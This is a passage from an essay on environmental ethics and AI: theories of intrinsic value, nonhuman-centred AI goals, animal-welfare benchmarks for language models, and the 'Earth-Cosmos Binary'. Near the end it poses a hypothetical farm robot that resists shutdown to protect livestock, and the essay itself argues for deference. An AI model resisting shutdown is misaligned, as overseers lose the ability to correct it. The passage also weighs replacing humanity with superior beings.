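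Owe and colleagues cite research crediting human activity with creating new species, including at least six crops, a mosquito and a damselfly. Rolston's argument applies only partly to these species, because he also values the natural process by which species arise. Baum and Owe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, make the same point about "artificial biodiversity", which would come from different processes.

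The server is a harder case than a new crop because its lineages arose through variation and selection, although people chose the rules. The programs don't interbreed, so by one common definition they aren't species. But their lineages have histories that nobody could reproduce, and someone who values species for their histories would regret losing them. A backup would change that judgement, much as the prospect of resurrecting extinct animals changes how people judge extinction. Some philosophers think resurrection would restore the lost value, while critics call it unnatural.

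### Ecosystems

Ecocentrists value the whole system of living things and their surroundings. Aldo Leopold, an American forester, wrote in 1949 that people should judge an action by whether it protects the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of the biotic community. He offered no theory to support this. Rolston and others have since argued that organisms cannot survive without ecosystems, and that the relationships within an ecosystem make it worth more than the sum of its parts. The first point shows only that ecosystems are useful to organisms, so the argument that ecosystems have intrinsic value depends on the second.

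In 1980 Callicott turned Leopold's sentence into a supreme principle. He held that only the biotic community has intrinsic value and that its members matter for what they contribute to it. On this view, if protecting a forest requires killing some of its deer, people ought to kill them. The same reasoning seems to apply to humans, who are also members of the community and much more destructive than deer. Tom Regan, a philosopher of animal rights, called this disregard for individuals "environmental fascism".

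Callicott then revised his theory to grant intrinsic value to individuals as well as to communities, and added two rules for conflicts. Duties from older and closer communities, such as a family, take precedence over duties from newer and more impersonal ones, and stronger interests take precedence over weaker ones. Under these rules, a person's life outranks the health of a forest, but the forest's survival can outrank someone's wish for cheap garden furniture. The philosopher Norva Lo pointed out that he needed a third rule for cases where the first two conflict, and he later followed her suggestion.

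This answers Regan, though the rules for ranking duties now decide most of what Leopold's principle decided before. Not every ecocentrist puts people first, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rolston argued in 1996 that saving nature should sometimes take priority over feeding people, and critics again saw contempt for humans, this time for the poorest.

Ecocentrists also disagree about artificial ecosystems. Robert Elliot holds that a natural origin adds value, so even a perfectly restored wetland is worth less than one nobody damaged. Eric Katz regards the restored wetland as an artefact with only instrumental value. Neither would regret the loss of the simulated world. But someone who values ecosystems for their webs of relationships and their capacity to produce new forms will find both in the simulation. Witkowski and Schwitzgebel think researchers may eventually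 create artificial ecosystems as worth preserving as natural ones.

### Diversity

A group is more diverse if it has more types of member, if the types differ more from one another and, on most definitions, if its members are spread more evenly among them. Philosophers usually discuss the value of biodiversity or human diversity, but in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, Baum and Owe (2024) use thought experiments to examine whether diversity of any kind is good in itself.

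In the first, the universe is about to vanish, and humanity can save three objects in a space capsule that nobody will ever open. Baum and Owe would rather send a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. They might prefer this because the objects would be the last relics of civilisation, so they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which people know only that they differ from one another. Baum and Owe still prefer one of each, even if chance fills the capsule. Since use, history and human decisions can no longer explain the preference, they conclude that they must value the diversity itself. The only exception is when the capsule must hold three people in excruciating pain, where they tentatively prefer that all three have the same kind of pain.

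The second experiment is about whether to put the Amazon rainforest in a box that makes its contents as diverse as possible and changes nothing else. The philosopher Katie McShane has argued that there can be too much biodiversity, and imagines a world so varied that nature loses all unity and cohesion. Baum and Owe answer that such a world sounds bad because its ecosystems would stop working, which is an instrumental harm that the experiment excludes. They lean towards using the box, though they admit that a moderate amount of diversity also has some appeal. Given 100 items, they would choose 80 to 90 types in uneven numbers rather than make every item unique, because one of everything makes a monotonous pattern.

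They give diversity little weight against other values. If a genie could rearrange the whole universe, one of them would use diversity only to break ties, and the other would give up only a little of some other value for it. By contrast, Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, asks what one would hope to find on a planet that humans will never see or affect, and concludes that a rich plurality of forms of existence has "immense value". But his planet gains life, then minds, then art and argument as it becomes more diverse, so the thought experiment can't show how much of the value comes from diversity alone. The capsule example isolates diversity better, but it can't persuade anyone who is indifferent to blarghs.

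The capsule test does not depend on whether the objects are natural, so the shutdown would destroy something of value. The loss may be greater than one would expect from the number of lineages, because the programs are so unlike anything else. Under Baum and Owe's weighting, however, a modest benefit to people or animals from the saved electricity could justify the shutdown.

### Beauty

Many people think that beauty exists only for someone who perceives it. If so, a beautiful thing matters because of its admirers, and the theory locates value in subjects. The survey counts beauty as an object-based value because some philosophers, including G. E. Moore, have held that a thing can be beautiful even if nobody recognises it. Rolston says the same of nature. Schwitzgebel disagrees, holding that aesthetic value needs at least an imagined spectator. Defenders of the object-based view can reply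 that colour, form and symmetry belong to the object whether or not anyone is looking. But even if a mountain is symmetrical when no one is looking, the goodness of that symmetry still seems to need a spectator.

People readily attribute aesthetic value to artificial things, because art is the standard example of it. Philosophers have also found it in industrial sites, shopping centres and robots. Allen Carlson argues that appreciating nature properly takes scientific understanding, as appreciating a painting takes some knowledge of art history. The server displays nothing, so an untrained visitor would see only a metal box, while a specialist reading the code might find the parasites as elegant as orchids. On Moore's view, shutting down the server would destroy that elegance even if no specialist had ever read the code.

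### Everything

Omnists extend intrinsic value to more or less everything. Scott Davison argues that no clear line separates things that have it from things that lack it, and that it is better for something to exist than not, so even the number 7 may have intrinsic value. Luciano Floridi sees no good reason to deny value to anything that contains information, and he thinks everything contains some. Freya Mathews argues that all matter may be fundamentally interconnected, and she extends the value that ecocentrists find in ecosystems to all matter. She would rather work with old suburbs and derelict factories than bulldoze them, because she sees them as part of a living cosmos too.

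Davison's first argument is weak as it stands, because a distinction can be real without a clear line. Some men are bald and others are not, even though no clear line separates them. The larger worry, which Owe raised in earlier work, is that valuing everything equally gives no reason to do one thing rather than another. If everything that exists has equal value, a library's ashes are worth as much as the library, and a server is worth as much switched off as running. Omnists respond that some things have more value than others. Davison gives more value to complex things, Mathews to things that are complex and interconnected, and Floridi wants people to protect and expand the world's information.

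These gradings guide choices, but every choice then depends on complexity or information, and the claim that everything has *some* value adds little. The gradings also need a suitable measure. By the standard used in communications engineering, a disk of random digits can hold more information than a disk of evolved programs, but hardly anyone would save the random digits first. With a suitable measure, Floridi, Davison and Mathews would all have reason to object to the shutdown, without having to settle whether the programs are alive or feel anything.

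### If nobody had built the server

Suppose that explorers find the same patterns of competing code running in crystals on a distant moon, where they arose without a designer. Katz and Elliot would then consider the code a natural system of great value instead of a worthless artefact. Rolston's case for species would be stronger, and so would Taylor's if wildness matters. A hedonist's judgement would stay the same, as would judgements based on diversity, form or information, because these depend on what the code is like now.

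Witkowski and Schwitzgebel give a reason to doubt that origin matters so much. People would not destroy microbes on another planet as casually as they kill bacteria with antibiotics. If the microbes turned out to be artificial, left behind by an earlier civilisation, they would hardly seem worth less, and might seem more awe-inspiring. But alien microbes would also be extremely useful to science, and people may be reluctant to destroy them for that reason alone, which makes the example less decisive.

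### Character and relationships

Virtue ethics begins with character rather than with a valuable object, so its main question about the shutdown concerns the technician's character. A technician who wipes out a ten-year-old world without a thought may be callous or incurious, whereas first asking whether anybody wants a copy shows care. Critics call this approach human-centred because it aims at a good human life. Its defenders reply that such a life includes friendship, which requires caring about friends for their own sake, and that it may require caring about nature in the same way. Owe and colleagues also question the assumption that only humans can have virtues, and suggest that an advanced AI might have some.

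The seven theories also omit Coeckelbergh's own approach, which is more surprising. He and Gunkel argue that moral standing arises from relationships rather than from properties such as sentience or life. On their view, a family dog has standing because of its place in the household, and a robot could acquire standing in a similar way. The programs on the server might have some standing if a researcher had spent years following their lineages and naming them, but if nobody had a relationship with them, it is hard to see where their standing would come from. The same seems to hold for an animal that suffers where no human will ever meet it, which is the main difficulty for the approach. A defender can answer that people never encounter sentience in the abstract, and learn which beings to care about by living with them.

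The survey is organised by which kinds of things have intrinsic value, a question that Coeckelbergh rejects elsewhere. It mentions his approach only in the conclusion, where it says that existing work on relationships can be read as emphasising extrinsic value. That reading depends on an ambiguity in the word "intrinsic" that Witkowski and Schwitzgebel identify. The word can mean that a being deserves consideration for its own sake, or that it deserves consideration because of properties it has apart from its relationships. Parents may care about a child because she is theirs and still care about her for her own sake. Standing that comes from a relationship can therefore be intrinsic in the first sense but not in the second.

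The survey defines intrinsic value in the first sense, so it could have included Coeckelbergh's approach among its theories. Baum and Owe later adopted the second sense, in which something has intrinsic value only if it would be good even with no relation to anything else. Their example is Napoleon's hat, which people may value as an end, but only because Napoleon wore it. In this second sense, neither the hat nor a robot that matters because of its place in a family has intrinsic value.

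## Goals for AI that go beyond human interests

Someone designing an AI to respect nonhumans would have to choose among these theories, but Owe and colleagues do not. While discussing machines that might hold moral views, they observe that AI ethics concentrates on "aligning" AI with human values and add that AI systems should arguably have "less anthropocentric values" instead. They do not specify those values or explain how an engineer would build them in. In closing, they list more autonomous AI and robotics, along with factory farms, deforestation and space exploration, as issues where valuing nonhumans for their own sake could make the difference between extremely good and catastrophic outcomes for them. They add that people must also value the right nonhumans in the right ways, since some may not merit being valued this way.

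The phrase "less anthropocentric" gives a designer very little guidance, because it would describe even an AI that gave a chimpanzee's pain a thousandth of the weight of a person's. Owe and Baum's other papers go further.

### Proposals for present-day AI

Owe and Baum found that most statements of AI ethics ignored nonhumans and suggested changes, which Owe summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2021). One is to name nonhumans in statements of principle. The Montréal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, already requires AI to "permit the growth of the well-being of all sentient beings". Owe offers a stronger version, in which the "main objective" of developing and using AI must be to promote the wellbeing and flourishing of all sentient beings and nature, now and in the long run.

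The two principles would have very different effects. A program that reads X-rays for human patients satisfies the Declaration because it does not stop any other creature from doing well. Taken literally, Owe's version rules the program out, since its main objective is to help people. Her principle makes more sense as a goal for AI as a whole than as a test for each product.

Owe also wants organisations to consider projects that benefit nonhumans when they decide what to build. Her example is Microsoft's AI for Earth programme, which supported Wild Me, a project that monitors endangered species using image analysis. Baum and Owe mention another project in the programme, which plans mosquito control to reduce both dengue fever and environmental disruption. Both are good examples of AI that helps nonhumans, but an anthropocentrist could support either one, so they are weak evidence that anyone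 values nonhumans for their own sake.

AI can also harm nonhumans by accident. Owe argues that it would be better not to use a system that would harm them enough. Baum and Owe cite a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training a single model can emit as much greenhouse gas as one or several cars over their lifetimes. Baum and Owe suggest deciding when AI is worth its energy with tools such as the social cost of carbon, which puts a price on the damage from each tonne emitted. But economists mostly count damage to people, so a developer who relied on the standard price could ignore most of the harm to other species.

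Baum and Owe think that research on self-driving cars has similarly neglected the environment. Many researchers have studied whom a car should hit when a crash is unavoidable, a situation that will rarely arise. Far fewer have studied whether self-driving cars will save fuel through better-planned trips or waste it by drawing people away from buses and bicycles.

Baum and Owe are also concerned about bias. Machine learning finds patterns in data, so it tends to reproduce any prejudices in the data. Researchers in ecolinguistics, the study of how language represents the living world, have found that English favours humans over nonhumans. For instance, people use "nature" to mean whatever humans have not affected, as if humans were not part of it. Baum and Owe suspected that AI would pick up such biases, and researchers have since begun to test language models for them.

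### How language models treat animals

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) reports a test of 17 language models on statements that discriminate against animals because of their species. The test measured whether each model recognised a statement as speciesist and whether it judged the statement morally wrong. Models recognised 86% of the statements on average. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick recognised 89% but condemned only 42.6%. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, recognised 47.2% and condemned 22.8%, and ranked 16th of 17 on condemnation.

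More reasoning did not affect all models in the same way. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was 11% less accurate than the company's chat model at recognising speciesism but showed 8% more moral consideration for animals. On the moral question, every model answered with more than 90% confidence at least 43% of the time.

Most of these models can identify speciesism but often do not object to it, so teaching them more about animal ethics may not change their values. Whether their low rate of condemnation is a bias depends on whether speciesism is wrong. Someone who shares Passmore's view that human interests are paramount could regard that rate as correct.

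A model may also act differently toward animals than its written answers suggest. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) criticizes earlier tests on these grounds, because they all scored written answers. One of them, MANTA, hides an animal welfare issue in an everyday request and then pushes back against the model's answer three times, to see whether the model raises the issue unprompted and holds its position. A model that does both might still buy bullfight tickets when it has a booking tool. Newer tests therefore study models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. *HarvestBench* (2026), for example, measures whether agents will pay to avoid killing animals.

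### Learning values from those who cannot state them

Some researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want AI to infer what people value by observing their behaviour. Baum and Owe doubt that this would work for nonhumans, since it is unreliable even for humans. They suggest that computer scientists study alternatives, such as proxies, but accept that someone still has to work out how a real system would use them. In their paper on environmental ethics, they concede that any alternative to human-centred alignment may be hard to implement.

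A more direct method is to train a model to care about animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with training documents. Its main test has 26 questions covering 13 ethical dimensions of animal welfare. The researchers also asked 15 questions about compassion for humans and related matters, and ran separate tests for power-seeking and for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction. The designers have already decided that animal suffering matters, so the method doesn't depend on finding out what animals think. In the survey's terms, they have replaced a subject-based theory with an object-based one, and they have to defend that choice to people who disagree.

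### The cosmic genie

That choice would matter much more if an AI became powerful enough to remake the world. Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, explore this possibility by imagining that humans discover a genie that will grant exactly one wish. The genie can do anything the laws of physics allow, such as taking planets apart and rebuilding them as swarms of machines around their stars. It cannot reason about morality, so humans can ask it to maximise expected utility, for example, but they cannot ask it to work out what is right and do it.

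Discussions of advanced AI often involve a machine that misunderstands its goal, such as one that is told to maximise happiness and fills the universe with smiley faces. With a genie that made no such mistakes, people would still have to decide what to want.

Even a perfectly executed wish could produce an extremely monotonous universe. If the wish is for as much wellbeing as possible, the genie might find the small arrangement of matter that produces the most wellbeing and repeat it across the universe. If the wish is for flourishing ecosystems, it might do the same with an ecosystem. Such repetition is not inevitable, since a few planet-sized minds might produce more wellbeing than countless small ones, and an ecocentrist who values biodiversity would ask for something more varied.

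This is the choice on which Baum and Owe split in their later paper on diversity, one using diversity only as a tiebreaker and the other giving it a small weight. Suppose the genie offers two universes, with invented scores out of 100:

| Universe | Wellbeing | Diversity | Score with a 5% weight on diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95 |
| B | 98 | 60 | 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1 |

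A wins under the tiebreaker rule because its wellbeing score is 100 and B's is 98, and A would still win if B scored 99.99. B wins if diversity gets a 5% weight. With these scores, the choice switches from A to B at about 3.2%, so two people who both give diversity a "small" weight could choose different universes.

The result also depends on the scale. If the wisher scored diversity out of 10 instead of 100, B would get 6 for diversity and 93.4 overall, and A would win with the same 5% weight. The tiebreaker rule avoids this problem, but under it diversity matters only if two universes tie exactly. That could happen if different tiles produced equal wellbeing, in which case the genie could mix them without reducing wellbeing.

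An actual AI might be less rigid than the genie, since it could learn and its makers might be able to correct it. But the example shows why a machine that optimises needs more than a phrase like "less anthropocentric values". It needs a rule for trading one value against another, and small differences in that rule can change everything it builds.

### The Difficult Question

A genie told to maximise wellbeing would not necessarily keep humans. Evolution shaped human bodies for reproduction, not wellbeing, and the same matter could probably support more wellbeing in another form. Baum and Owe therefore pose what they call the Difficult Question: should humanity be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant respect if all humans would die as a result?

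The case for replacing humans with artificial beings draws on the argument against anthropocentrism. If being human has no moral importance in itself, and other beings would have more of what does matter, then keeping humans looks like favouritism. Derek Shiller defended such replacement on moral grounds in 2017. One objection is the intuition that humanity is good despite its flaws and that its extinction would be an immense loss. It also seems unfair to ask people to cause the deaths of everyone they love. Many ethical theories do not require anyone to produce the best possible outcome, and conservationists often value keeping things roughly as they are.

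Baum and Owe also ask the question about all life on Earth, which shows that the difficulty extends beyond humans. Someone who cared about whales but not people would still hesitate to replace every whale with something better. Baum and Owe leave aside the possibility of humans merging with machines, because it is then unclear whether anyone has been replaced.

Rejecting anthropocentrism does not by itself commit anyone to replacement. Most people think it is wrong to kill a person to make room for a happier one, even though both are human. A theory that judges actions only by how much value they produce has trouble explaining why, but the wrong is easy to explain if people have duties to individuals, and those duties can extend to whales. The argument for replacement therefore needs a second premise, that people ought to maximise value, and someone who wants AI to respect nonhumans can reject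 that premise.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe propose a compromise between keeping the present world and building a better one. Their "Earth-Cosmos Binary" would preserve Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearrange the matter in the rest of the reachable universe to best satisfy some measure of value. They set out the proposal in a preprint dated September 2022, and Baum (2026) lists the paper as published in *Futures* in April 2026.

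Neither side gives up much under the compromise. The Milky Way has an estimated 100 billion to a trillion stars, and the universe has about as many galaxies. If galaxies were equally useful, the optimisers would lose at most one part in 100 billion of the universe by setting aside the whole Milky Way, though they would lose a larger share of the part they could reach. Life on Earth has barely used anything beyond the solar system, apart from observing it and launching five probes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar proposal in 2014, in which an AI would turn almost everything outside the Milky Way into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

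Baum and Owe also think the binary might even be the best option. Earth has a biosphere, so preserving it may be worth more than improving it, which may not be true of a lifeless planet. The compromise might also prevent a war between people who disagree about how to use such powerful technology. And if the optimisation went wrong and produced a universe of smiley faces, Earth would survive. Baum and Owe acknowledge in a note that this last benefit depends on the boundary holding. A machine that misinterpreted its goal might also misinterpret its boundary, so the boundary could be least reliable when the optimisation goes wrong.

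A committed optimiser will object that Earth should be improved as well, just as someone might prefer planting a forest in a desert to leaving the desert alone. Baum and Owe have some sympathy with this objection and say they cannot definitively reject it. The opposite objection is that nobody should remake the universe at all. Rolston, for example, values the natural processes that shape even lifeless worlds. Baum and Owe reply that it would be almost unthinkable to turn Earth into another dead planet, so it seems good to turn dead planets into Earths. This reply supports preferring living planets to dead ones, but it doesn't support replacing a dead planet with a giant machine that feels pleasure.

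Others might prefer existing life and its superior successors to live side by side, perhaps with humans as pets or historical specimens. Baum and Owe answer that the successors might enjoy Earth more as a kind of wildlife reserve. A mathematical objection is that if a universe could contain infinite value, adding any finite amount would leave the total unchanged, so the binary might be no better than the alternatives. Baum and Owe leave open both this objection and the option of postponing the decision until humanity has thought about it longer.

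The plan leaves open where the boundary should run, what to optimise beyond it and what should happen on Earth. What happens on Earth matters most for animals alive today. Preserving life on Earth could mean preserving factory farms, and the plan does not rule this out. Baum and Owe also describe versions that set aside other inhabited planets or divide the universe among people with different moral views. If the universe were divided, people would not need to agree on one goal, but they would need to agree on how much each group should get.

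### Objections to nonhuman goals

Designers might not need separate goals for nonhumans if people already care about them, because an AI that served people well would then protect nonhumans too. Nearly all respondents in the Swedish and French surveys gave animal suffering some weight. Ecuador's constitution recognises the rights of nature, and European Union law on animal experiments recognises that animals have intrinsic value.

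Human concern for nonhumans may sometimes make explicit goals for them unnecessary. This is plausible for an AI that follows people's considered views, but much less so for one that learns from their behaviour. Owe and colleagues cite research in which people played down the moral status of animals they eat, and other studies suggesting that people learn anthropocentrism as they grow up. An AI trained on adult behaviour could learn it too. Human concern is also uneven. It may protect pandas but not fish, so relying on it is risky for any creature that people rarely think about. Owe warns that even a well-designed artificial general intelligence could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if it advanced only the interests of humans, or of other nonhumans.

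Another worry is that an AI that serves nonhumans against people's wishes would undermine human control. Baum's farm robot, for example, might conclude that the livestock should go free. If a farmer tried to switch it off, the robot would have a reason to resist, because it would judge the shutdown to be a threat to thousands of animals. If its estimate of chicken suffering were wrong, people might be unable to correct it.

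An AI could value animals for their own sake and still be limited in what it may do for them. A farm robot could point out that the cages cause suffering, suggest an alternative and refuse to carry out the worst practices, while still letting the farmer switch it off. *Alignment midtraining for animals* tests for corrigibility alongside compassion, which is a way to check whether training one weakens the other. But the more reliably the robot defers to the farmer, the more the animals' treatment depends on the farmer's wishes, and nonhuman goals were supposed to change that. Deference still seems better while nobody can verify an AI's moral judgement, because people can correct a robot that does too little for chickens more easily than one that resists correction for the chickens' sake.

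The last objection is that people disagree about which nonhumans count and how much. Baum and Owe reply that the particular theories are debatable, but that this is no reason to leave nonhumans out altogether. Owe adds that considering nonhumans does not require any single theory of which ones matter. Developers already build AI systems even though people also disagree about human values.

This reply is good enough for ordinary systems. A hedonist, a biocentrist and an ecocentrist can all agree that a travel agent should mention the bull's suffering, or that a company shouldn't waste energy on a useless model. They disagree when interests conflict. If deer are destroying a forest, Owe's proposed principle requires an AI to enhance both the wellbeing of the deer and the flourishing of the forest, which doesn't settle whether to shoot the deer. The genie needs an answer before it starts, whereas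 an AI that advises a forester can explain the disagreement and leave the decision to her.
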